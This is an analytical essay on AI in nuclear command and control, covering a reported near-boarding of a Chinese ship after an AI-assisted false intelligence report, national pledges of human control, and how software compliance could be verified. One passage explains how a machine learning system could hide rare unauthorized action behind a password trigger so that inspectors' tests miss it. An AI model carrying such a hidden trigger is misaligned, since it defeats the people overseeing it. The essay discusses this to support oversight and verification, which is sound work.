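On September 18, 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with AI (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Many outlets repeated the story, but the accounts described here all rely on CNN's four anonymous sources, so they are not independent evidence.

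*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives a detailed summary of the incident, which took place that spring during the war with Iran. An analyst at a special operations command questioned a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then had AI rewrite this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, which went out to others in the military.

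Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces passages from CNN in which two sources describe armed personnel getting ready to board, and two say that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war." The second claim is a guess about how China would have responded, although boarding a Chinese vessel by force could have led to a dangerous confrontation.

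The published accounts don't identify the chatbot or explain whether it invented the cargo, misread the manifest or drew a bad conclusion from accurate information. They also don't explain how much the analyst checked or what made officials look again. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered its questions. The accounts differ on the source of the mistake. CNN blames the chatbot, but according to a summary in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the analyst misidentified the material.

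Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. He may be right, but he also notes that CNN's report does not establish exactly how the analyst used AI. An analyst who checked the answer against an ambiguous manifest would have made a different mistake from one who pasted it into a report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see where the data came from.

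The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. If the analyst had written "a chatbot thinks this ship is carrying nuclear components," readers would probably have asked questions. A standard report made the same claim look like ordinary intelligence work. In June 1980, mismatched numbers on the screens helped officers recognize a fault, but a language model can present an error in a document with no visible inconsistencies.

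People were involved at every stage, so the incident is evidence both for and against human control. The analyst and the first readers passed on a false claim, and other officials later stopped the operation. Those officials had the underlying intelligence and enough time to examine it. The film's president has less than twenty minutes and no evidence of who fired the missile.

### Asking for more than a person's approval

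Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment used in developing nuclear options. In the ship case, this rule could have prompted officials to examine the cargo claim before any aircraft took off. In a nuclear crisis, an adviser could tell the president which parts of a briefing came from a model, and the president could ask whether anyone had confirmed them.

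If nearly every document is labeled "AI-assisted," people will soon stop noticing the label. A more useful disclosure would identify any important claim that rests on a model's output alone and attach the original evidence. According to Schuler's summary, CNN found no single standard across the US military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information, so what analysts are required to do may currently differ between offices.

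Shanahan recognizes that a president might have no time to ask about any of it, so he wants governments to study in advance how AI in conventional weapons, sensors and intelligence systems could influence a nuclear decision, and to have teams try to make those systems fail. He would also put firm limits on AI agents, which can act across networks by themselves, and ban some uses. When a crisis came, the riskiest software would already be out of the chain, and the president's advisers would know where the remaining weak points were.

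Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that a promise of human control can create "a false sense of security" because it doesn't specify how safe the system must be. They propose a numerical limit on the chance of an accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year, which would apply to any mix of people and software a country uses.

The idea of requiring a level of safety without prescribing how to achieve it is borrowed from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once told companies which safety features to install. From the 1970s they began to estimate how likely different accidents were, and by 1986 they had set a benchmark that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than 1 in 1 million per year of a reactor's operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains the difference using the example of a skydiver. A regulator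 can require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether the skydiver or an automatic device must open it.

To apply this to nuclear weapons, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that follows an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose AI software produces a false report of an attack once every ten years on average. A backup system misses 1 in 100 of these errors, the operators miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and the president orders a launch in 1 of 100 cases that get that far. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, which is the proposed limit. If the operators come to trust the software so much that they miss half the errors, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 200,000, and the system fails the test even though a human is still in the loop.

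The calculation treats human judgment as a safeguard that can fail, so officials would have to estimate how often it does and find ways to improve it. For instance, they could plant false alarms in drills and record how many the operators catch. The president's role in the decision would look the same, but the warning would have passed through safeguards with measured failure rates. If the estimated risk was too high, the government would have to remove the AI or strengthen the checks around it.

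The numbers are the weakness, because nobody knows how often a president would believe a false warning, and drills can't reproduce the fear of a real one. The simple multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is unlikely if they all rely on the same data. Saltini and Pan accept that human and organizational failures are hard to quantify, and they would keep several layers of protection as well as the numerical limit. They also accept that governments may find the risk impossible to estimate with confidence, or unacceptable even at 1 in 10 million. They think trying to estimate it would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a bare promise of human control guarantees.

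Neither proposal would help the president much in *A House of Dynamite*, because the warning in the film is not a computer error and any launch he ordered would be deliberate. More time would help him most, and he has more than his advisers suggest. One missile aimed at Chicago can't destroy the American submarine fleet, so he could wait until it landed, find out who had fired it and still be able to retaliate.

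## What governments have promised and how it could be checked

Most governments with nuclear weapons have promised that a person will make the decision to launch, though they can't easily promise a president more time to make it. The Arms Control Association has collected their statements. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five nuclear powers recognized by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), have all made some commitment of this kind, and so have India and Pakistan.

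Israel and North Korea, the other two nuclear-armed states, have not made such a promise. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so a promise about who controls them would be an awkward admission. North Korea instead passed a law in 2022 that orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether officers or machines would launch the strike.

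### Eight statements compared

| Statement | Key words |
|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defense act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
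| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | humans take "ultimate responsibility," and relevant weapons are "under human control" |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions |
| Russian report to the same conference | human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
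| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

Biden and Xi promised the least. A government could keep their promise while using one program to judge whether an attack was real and another to list the possible responses, as long as a leader chose from the list. The promise also doesn't cover anything that happens after the decision.

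The 2022 paper covers much more, because "informing" includes warning and advice, and "executing" includes the launch codes and crews. How much more depends on what counts as "critical." Software has discarded radar clutter for decades without anyone approving each discarded signal, and if it discarded a real missile, the president might never hear of it. The three governments presumably don't count this filtering as critical, since otherwise they were already breaking their promise when they made it, but they have not published a list of what does count. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds that no state has fully explained which actions must stay under human control.

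Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to its mission because they help to analyze and interpret vast amounts of data. Interpreting data is surely part of informing a president. Two months later the US government told the NPT conference that it would keep a human in the loop for informing the president "in all cases." Both statements can be true if a person reads what the software produces, but in that case the promise guarantees little more than that someone reads it.

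Section 1638 is the only one of the eight that is a law, so a new president can't drop it by issuing a new policy document. It covers carrying out the president's decision but not how the president reaches it. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* says that, under the section, AI must also not undermine the safeguards on the weapons or the authentication of orders. The article calls the section a mandate, which is a little strong, because Congress's wording, that AI "should not compromise" these principles, states a policy and doesn't impose a ban.

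China's phrase "ultimate responsibility" does not by itself require a human decision before a machine acts, since a leader can take responsibility for something a machine has already done. The second half of the sentence, about weapons being under human control, is a stronger commitment. Pakistan supports a principle and urges others to adopt it, but does not directly describe its own forces. It has also endorsed the outcome of a 2024 summit in South Korea, which repeated the 2022 language.

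The differences become clearer when the wording meets particular systems, all of them imaginary here.

| Imaginary system | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Section 1638 | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone judges whether a warning is real, and the president decides what to do | Consistent | Consistent | Probably conflicts |
| A language model writes the president's options and an officer skims them | Consistent | Consistent | Unclear |
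| The president's order goes straight to the missiles, with no crew | Consistent | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| The president switches on an automatic retaliation system before any attack | Unclear | Probably conflicts | Probably conflicts |

In the last row, a government could argue that the president made the decision by switching the system on. Russia's statement leaves even more room for this. It promises strict oversight by the country's highest leaders, and they would be the ones to put Perimeter into its automatic mode. (The available English version of the Russian report is a machine translation, so single words can't carry much weight.)

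### Russia's objection to undefined terms

In a comment on a UN resolution about military AI, Russia accepted human control over weapons as "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force bears the responsibility. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. It raised the same objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to a list of technical qualities that included reliability and explainability.

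Su and colleagues find that each country has its own idea of human control. Some may mean a human in the loop, while others mean a human on the loop, who only supervises. Two governments could therefore sign a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" and build very different systems. The term "NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) is also ambiguous. American officials use it for everything from watching for an attack to directing nuclear forces, while in China it refers mainly to the software of the technical command system.

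Yet Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role," is no better defined. Arms control terms usually get their meaning through negotiation, so a government that demands a legal definition before negotiating over a term can refuse indefinitely, and may do so to avoid being bound. Russia's objection would be more persuasive if Russia proposed definitions it would accept.

### The General Assembly votes

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The resolution "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear-armed states that have not yet done so to publish policies that confirm this commitment, explain how they put it into practice, and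 confirm that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons."

Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, regardless of their wording, and the request for information is weaker than the demand. States would report on their safeguards voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security," so a government could withhold nearly everything of interest.

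The UN General Assembly's record shows a vote of 118 to 9 on the resolution, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-weapon state voted in favor, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Elbahtimy, in *10 Issues to Watch in the 2026 Review Conference*, names France, Russia, Britain and the United States as opponents, so China presumably abstained. The resolution's preamble takes note of earlier promises by China, the United States, France and Britain, the last three of which voted against the resolution.

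They may have had several reasons. The resolution applies to whole command systems, while Biden and Xi had spoken only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It asks governments to show how their promises work in practice. It also begins by calling the elimination of these weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a position that nuclear powers rarely like to endorse.

American diplomats did explain their vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general, which that day's supporters often confuse with the nuclear resolution. They had supported the companion a year earlier. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes them explaining their opposition with a warning about "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The United Nations reports that the companion passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions.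 Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, so they seem to have objected to the nuclear text rather than to any discussion of military AI.

The companion resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first such meeting under UN auspices. The nuclear resolution put its subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session. RSIS sees the nuclear resolution as a useful platform for further talks, while *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, stresses that it is limited by rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Both readings are reasonable, but a platform for talks is of little use for checking software if none of the software's owners wants to take part.

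### A failed conference and two summits

The NPT's members meet every few years to review the treaty, and at the 2026 conference they had a chance to turn the national reports into a common text. The conference ended after four weeks in New York without an agreed outcome, the third consecutive failure according to *Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit group in Washington. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) adds that the conference did not address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. Even a common text would not have covered India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which are outside the treaty.

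At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons, called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. The parties have no nuclear weapons themselves, and all nine states that do boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report.

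At a summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a US-China channel on AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The phrase "always under human control" came from China's written account of the talks, not from a joint text, according to Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That account rests on Bessent's recollection, and the Treasury does not run nuclear forces.

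His words also differ from those of 2024. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be "involved in any military decisions" that "SI" makes. "SI" stands for "super intelligence," the term the White House said the leaders had agreed to use for AI. If it means only a future, very capable machine, the statement might not cover today's warning software and chatbots. "Any military decisions" is far broader than nuclear use and, taken literally, would rule out the automated settings on air defenses such as Patriot. "Involved" is weaker than "in control." People were involved at every stage when American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false AI-assisted report.

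In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) describes an agreement about major military strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The 2024 affirmation covers less but remains the firmer commitment, because both countries issued it and the General Assembly could quote it to them.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, let inspectors visit bases and check how many warheads a missile carried until it expired in February 2026. Software is harder to check because it has no size or shape to photograph, and technicians could replace it minutes after the inspectors left.

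An inspection thorough enough to be useful would also put the inspected country at risk. To prove that its launch network requires human approval, Russia would have to show American experts how the network works, including faults they could exploit in a war. The United States would be just as reluctant to open its own network to Russia. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that countries may have no way to verify that others keep humans in control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) includes recognizing this difficulty among its five principles for using AI in nuclear forces.

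Suppose a government opened its software to inspectors anyway. Inspectors could read a rule-based program line by line, but they would have to test a machine learning system, because its behavior depends on a huge set of numbers learned in training. If a program would act without approval in one situation out of a million, 10,000 randomly chosen tests would have about a 1% chance of revealing it. A government deliberately hiding this behavior would make it even rarer, for instance by requiring a password to trigger it.

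Cryptography can solve a small part of the verification problem. Engineers can calculate a short "fingerprint" from a program's code, and any change to the code would change the fingerprint. Inspectors who had approved one version could later use the fingerprint to confirm that a computer still held it, without rereading the code. They still wouldn't know whether that computer was the one connected to the missiles, or whether the officer using it ever rejected a recommendation.

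Outside evidence does not settle the matter either. Reporters could not tell from the procurement documents for the bunker in the Urals whether a person would have to approve a launch there.

A government that wanted an automatic retaliation system to frighten its enemies would have to announce it, but one that automated warning and advice to save time would gain nothing by saying so. The violations most likely to stay secret are therefore in the steps before the launch decision, which most of the eight statements don't clearly cover.

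### Checks a government can run on itself

The promises still have some value. An officer who knows that national policy requires a human decision has grounds to object to a new system that would violate it, and a legislator can ask the Pentagon how it complies. But they can check only their own country's forces, so a rival government has to trust what it is told.

NTI recommends that countries start with their own fail-safe measures, the steps a country can take against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. In a fail-safe review, a government would search its own forces for ways such a launch could happen and fix what it found. The review could begin immediately, without a treaty or a rival's agreement, which is a great advantage after three failed NPT conferences. Outside reviewers would probably find more, since an organization may not notice faults it has grown used to. The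 GAO's 1981 report on NORAD's false alarms shows that auditors can examine a secret warning system and publish some of what they learn, though a Russian auditor seems very unlikely to publish a similar report on Perimeter.

A review needs a way to decide whether new software is safe enough. Specialists at a 2025 workshop knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand the use of AI in NC3, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025). The Federation has since proposed that the United States develop a framework for assessing them. Shanahan cautions that no current model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, and would apply the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to add AI.

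That principle can be taken too far, because requiring proof for all software could block a program that caught faults like the one in NORAD's circuit. A better rule might require the most proof for software that would be hard to overrule in a crisis, and less for software that only compares a display with the raw data.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes requiring military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Reporting has provided some openness elsewhere in arms control. Here, officials could easily issue more statements like the STRATCOM commander's, which confirm that AI is in use without revealing where. Reports would be more informative if officials had to answer fixed questions, such as which steps between the first sensor and the launch crew a machine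 can complete without approval.

### Agreements between rivals

Those same steps could be a starting point for shared definitions. Governments don't need to agree on what "meaningful" means if they can agree on a list: who confirms that a warning is real, who chooses the options a leader sees, who orders a launch and who carries it out. Each government could then state whether a person must approve each step. Su and colleagues suggest something similar. They ask nuclear-armed states to identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilizing, and to begin with goals that are easy to reach. They favor existing forums, including the international summits on responsible military AI.

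Progress is slow. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. Its statement to the ban treaty's conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), still urged the five NPT nuclear powers to begin technical talks on best practice. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a November article in the association's magazine, argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards."

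Governments could also agree not to use AI for particular tasks. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommends against using it for automated retaliatory launch, and rates fully autonomous nuclear weapons as highly risky because today's technology has difficulty identifying objects, planning routes without satellite navigation and resisting cyberattacks. Such a limit is narrow enough to define, but it would ban systems few governments admit to wanting and would not cover the tools they are buying. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticizes promises in general on the same grounds, arguing that avoiding a Skynet "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches."

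Some of those risks come from non-nuclear weapons. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, according to Su and colleagues. One strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Both governments could have kept their promises of human control and still left a person less than a minute to make that judgment.

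An agreement not to strike each other's nuclear command and warning sites would address this danger more directly, and a violation would be easy to see. But the agreement would be hardest to keep in a war where it mattered, because many of these sites also serve conventional forces, which gives an enemy ordinary military reasons to attack them. Ukrainian drones with AI guidance have already damaged Russian early-warning radars.

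The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September might help after something has gone wrong. If an American aircraft were approaching a Chinese ship because of a faulty report, a call to Beijing could explain the mistake before anyone fired. But the government at fault has to notice its error first, and the caller has to admit to a weakness that the other side could exploit. The person who answers also has to believe the explanation. A caller planning an attack might give the same one, so the channel will work better if both sides have already used it for small incidents.

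Where governments can't verify software, they could rely on physical barriers. If crews store warheads apart from their missiles, no program can launch a nuclear attack until people have spent hours fitting the warheads, and inspectors could confirm the arrangement without examining any code. Countries with vulnerable silos will object that an enemy could destroy the missiles before crews fit the warheads. The objection is reasonable, but weaker for a country whose submarines would survive an attack. Current practice is moving the other way. Su and colleagues report that India has begun to put its Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which allow the army to fit the warheads in advance.

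## Whether the fiction has changed policy or opinion

Some officials seem to be responding to films when they promise human control. General Anthony Cotton assured an audience that STRATCOM had no WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, so he evidently expected people to be thinking of the film. His remark doesn't mean the film affected what STRATCOM built.

To credit a story with changing policy, a historian needs evidence that officials knew the story and then did something they would not have done otherwise. The second part is much harder to show, partly because novelists and screenwriters often get their ideas from the same experts who advise governments.

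### President Reagan's question

*WarGames* is the best-documented case. In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) reconstructs it from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about arms talks, he described the plot in detail to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him, "the problem is much worse than you think."

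Fifteen months of memos and studies followed. On September 17, 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a national security directive on protecting telecommunications and computers.

Vessey could answer quickly because specialists had known about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that a skilled person could break into a computer network that users could reach from unprotected places. Vessey passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and that those countries could someday do the same to American ones.

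Ware had also helped with the film. Its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, weren't sure whether a hacker could reach NORAD's computer by telephone. Ware, who had helped design the real computer's software, told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home on weekends. Reagan therefore heard through the film a warning that Ware had first given as a government adviser 16 years earlier.

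The film could also reach the president unusually easily. Reagan, a former actor, often watched new films at Camp David, and Lasker has told MEL Magazine that his family was friends with the Reagans.

### What the directive did

The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), orders agencies to secure any system that handles classified information. It authorizes the NSA director to examine government computers for weaknesses and to approve security standards. It does not mention *WarGames*, nuclear weapons or launch decisions. The released copy has a gap before paragraph 13, where the censors probably removed a passage about foreign governments acquiring real estate that appears at that point in an undated White House draft.

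NSDD-145 deals only with computer break-ins, which were what had worried Reagan. It does not cover giving a computer control of missiles, and the United States had no system like WOPR, the computer that controls them in *WarGames*.

CIA records complicate even the link to computer security. According to a CIA routing slip attached to an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, 1983, less than 12 weeks after Reagan asked his question. Its draft added computers, which the CIA officer who wrote the slip considered a significant change. The timing fits Kaplan's account, but neither the draft nor the slip mentions the film.

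The directive then nearly left out computers. According to a February note by the CIA (1984), the agency's deputy director had succeeded in limiting a draft to communications. The NSA then wrote a new draft with "all the things we were against in the earlier version." In April, according to a CIA memo, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency urged the defense secretary not to accept what was supposed to be the final text. That month, a House subcommittee issued its own report on computer security, which GAO cited in its 1985 testimony on the directive.

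A draft of the directive left out computers, which would be strange if the directive were simply an answer to Reagan's question. The NSA also had its own reason to want computers included, because it stood to gain authority over other agencies' systems. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving a spy agency power over civilian computers and later got Congress to pass a law that overrode the directive.

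New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. That is fair if it means the film influenced what officials paid attention to. Ware's concerns had not reached the top of the government before the film, and afterward the president was asking about them. The film probably hastened the work on computer security, and it may be why the rewrite covered computers at all. But the expertise came from people like Ware and Latham, the agencies fought among themselves over the terms, and the episode did not change who or what could launch a missile.

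### How the Air Force answered Hollywood

*Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove* seem to have alarmed the Air Force enough that it made a film in reply. *The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr, 2010) describes "SAC Command Post," a documentary from 1963 and 1964. The film shows the gold telephone that linked SAC to Washington and the steps crews had to take together, and its message is that an "unauthorized launch" could not trigger a nuclear war.

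Burr infers the motive partly from dates. An officer in the documentary reads a newspaper that appears to be from June 1963, two months after *The New York Times* quoted Stanley Kubrick on his plans for a film about a psychotic general. The inference is reasonable, but Burr has no order or memo that confirms it. He also has no evidence that the Air Force ever showed the documentary. He suggests that a film about SAC's readiness for war may have seemed awkward to officials when President Lyndon Johnson wanted calmer relations with Moscow.

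The documentary leaves out the government's secret delegation of launch authority to some commanders. The Air Force was defending its reputation. Burr's account contains no sign that either story led the Air Force to change its procedures.

The United States decided to put electronic locks on some of its nuclear weapons years before *Dr. Strangelove* opened in January 1964, so the film did not prompt that decision. In an essay that Common Dreams (2014) republished, the journalist Eric Schlosser describes a visit by members of Congress to NATO bases in December 1960. Harold Agnew, a physicist who went with them, saw German planes carrying American atomic bombs, with only one American sentry to stop anyone from taking off. The Kennedy administration soon decided to put coded switches in NATO's weapons. The Air Force and Navy resisted locks on the weapons in their sole custody, and American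 bombers and missiles did not get them until the early 1970s.

There is stronger evidence that officials paid attention to Peter George's novel *Red Alert* (1958), on which Kubrick based the film. According to Schlosser, a senior Defense Department official sent a copy to every member of the Pentagon's scientific advisory committee on ballistic missiles, and people at the Pentagon took it seriously as a cautionary tale. Schlosser does not describe anything the committee did as a result.

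The strategists also influenced the film. In Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005), Thomas Schelling recalls an afternoon and evening that he and two other nuclear theorists spent with Kubrick and George. The novel was about bombers, and the group had to make its plot work in an age of long-range missiles. "We had a hell of a time getting that damn war started," Schelling says. They decided that starting it required somebody crazy in the Air Force.

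Ken Adam, who designed the war room in *Dr. Strangelove*, says in Far Out's *Ronald Reagan believed that war room in Stanley Kubrick film 'Dr. Strangelove'* that the newly elected Reagan asked to see the room, believing it was in the Pentagon. The article cites no record of the request, so this popular story is probably best treated as legend.

### Biden, the Entity and a missile defense memo

President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, the film that introduced the Entity, at Camp David before issuing an executive order on AI in October 2023. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, told Fortune (2023) that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about." Reed's wording suggests that the film added to an existing worry. The film came out in 2023, too late to have inspired the American promise of August 2022 to keep humans in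 control of nuclear use.

*A House of Dynamite* drew an official reaction within weeks. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the Missile Defense Agency wrote an internal memo on October 16, 2025, calling the film's scenario inaccurate, so that its leaders would not be "surprised" by the topic. The agency claimed a "100% accuracy rate" in tests of its interceptors for more than a decade, which Senator Markey's office challenged in a letter. Kimball (2025), in *Film Perspective*, counts 12 successes in 21 tests since 1999, or 57%, close to the 61% given in the film. The agency's figure and Kimball's could both be accurate because they cover different periods. The dispute was over whether the interceptors work, but the film is at least as much about a president with a few minutes to choose a war plan.

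### Testing whether science fiction changes opinions

Fiction could also affect policy indirectly, by changing what the public will accept. According to a summary in Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), the political scientists J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave argue that people build "synthetic experiences" from stories, and that these can mix with what they know or displace it. The theory seems especially relevant to nuclear war, since nobody has real experience of a missile exchange to compare with the films.

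Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested whether science fiction affects opinion on a related subject, autonomous weapons. In the experiment, which they describe in Good Authority, they showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be on their minds, and half answered afterward. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

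The label made no significant difference, which matched an earlier finding by Carpenter. Asking about the films first also made no significant difference across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and among the most devoted viewers only, the effect was stronger when the film questions came first.

Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans fear these weapons for reasons that have little to do with movies. Few participants mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears in their own words. This is good evidence that campaigners are not frightening the public with a label, but weaker evidence about the films. The experiment could use a few questions to remind people of *The Terminator*, but it could not create a comparison group that had grown up without it. It could also miss small effects, because with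 500 people in each half, a difference on a yes-or-no question would have to be about 6 percentage points to be statistically significant.

People who already distrust powerful machines may enjoy stories about them, which could also explain the result for devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter could randomly assign the order of the questions, but not how many films people had watched.

The experiment did not cover nuclear command, but newer research comes closer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had 1,000 Americans watch the two-minute trailer for *A House of Dynamite* and another 1,000 watch something unrelated. According to Kimball, the trailer's viewers were less likely to say that nuclear weapons keep people safe (44.9% said so) and more likely to want a world without them (75.6%). He doesn't give the other group's answers, so the size of the effect is unclear. He is sure that the whole film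 would have a stronger effect, but the test couldn't show that, or whether the trailer's effect lasted a week. The test also included no questions about machines.

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz studied reactions to an automated Russian nuclear threat, but they didn't show participants any fiction. To test directly whether fiction changes opinion, researchers could show a film about a computer that controls nuclear weapons to some participants, chosen at random, and then ask all participants how much of a launch decision they would leave to software.

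Even that experiment might miss the kind of influence *WarGames* had, because a survey measures the average response of many people. Reagan was a single, unusually receptive viewer, and his question mattered because he could order the government to answer it.

### Do the stories inform or mislead?

Defenders of the fiction can argue that it helps people imagine unlikely failures. A probability in a safety report is easy to ignore, and Ware's warning about networks got little attention until a movie showed a teenager doing what he had warned about. Stories may also help sustain the norm that people should control nuclear weapons. Cotton's promise is a small example. A commander who proposed a WOPR to an audience that knew the movie would have to explain why the result would be different.

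But the norm has sources other than fiction. The United States reserved the launch decision for the president in 1948, before any of these stories appeared, and leaders have an interest in keeping that power. Fiction may make the norm easier to defend even if it did not create it.

Critics argue that the stories focus attention on the wrong danger. Ed Finn, whose *New York Times* article Young and Carpenter discuss, thinks people worry too much about rogue machines. He calls this "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because stories influence decisions about how the systems should operate. On this view, an official who has ruled out a Skynet may think the problem is solved and then approve software that ranks the president's options using bad data. Cotton, for example, ruled out a WOPR while asking for AI to help produce options faster.

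The criticism is right about *Colossus* and *The Terminator* but unfair to the genre. In *Fail-Safe*, a faulty component sends bombers to Moscow; in *WarGames*, officers mistake a simulation for an attack; and *A House of Dynamite* is about haste. Together, they give a fairly good list of what to worry about. But audiences choose what to remember, and after seeing *WarGames*, Reagan asked about hackers, not about who should hold the launch keys.

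Finn's claim also needs evidence that worrying about rebellious machines leaves people less worried about other failures. It might instead make them suspicious of all military software. Young and Carpenter's participants raised various moral and practical objections to autonomous weapons, which suggests that the public is not fixated on robot uprisings. Their survey did not measure the views of the officials who buy the software.

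In Yvonne Rousseau's account, the computers in *The Beast of Heaven* never rebel, so the novel could be a useful corrective to stories in which computers do. But the recorded responses to the novel are literary, and none connects it to a policy debate or a government decision.
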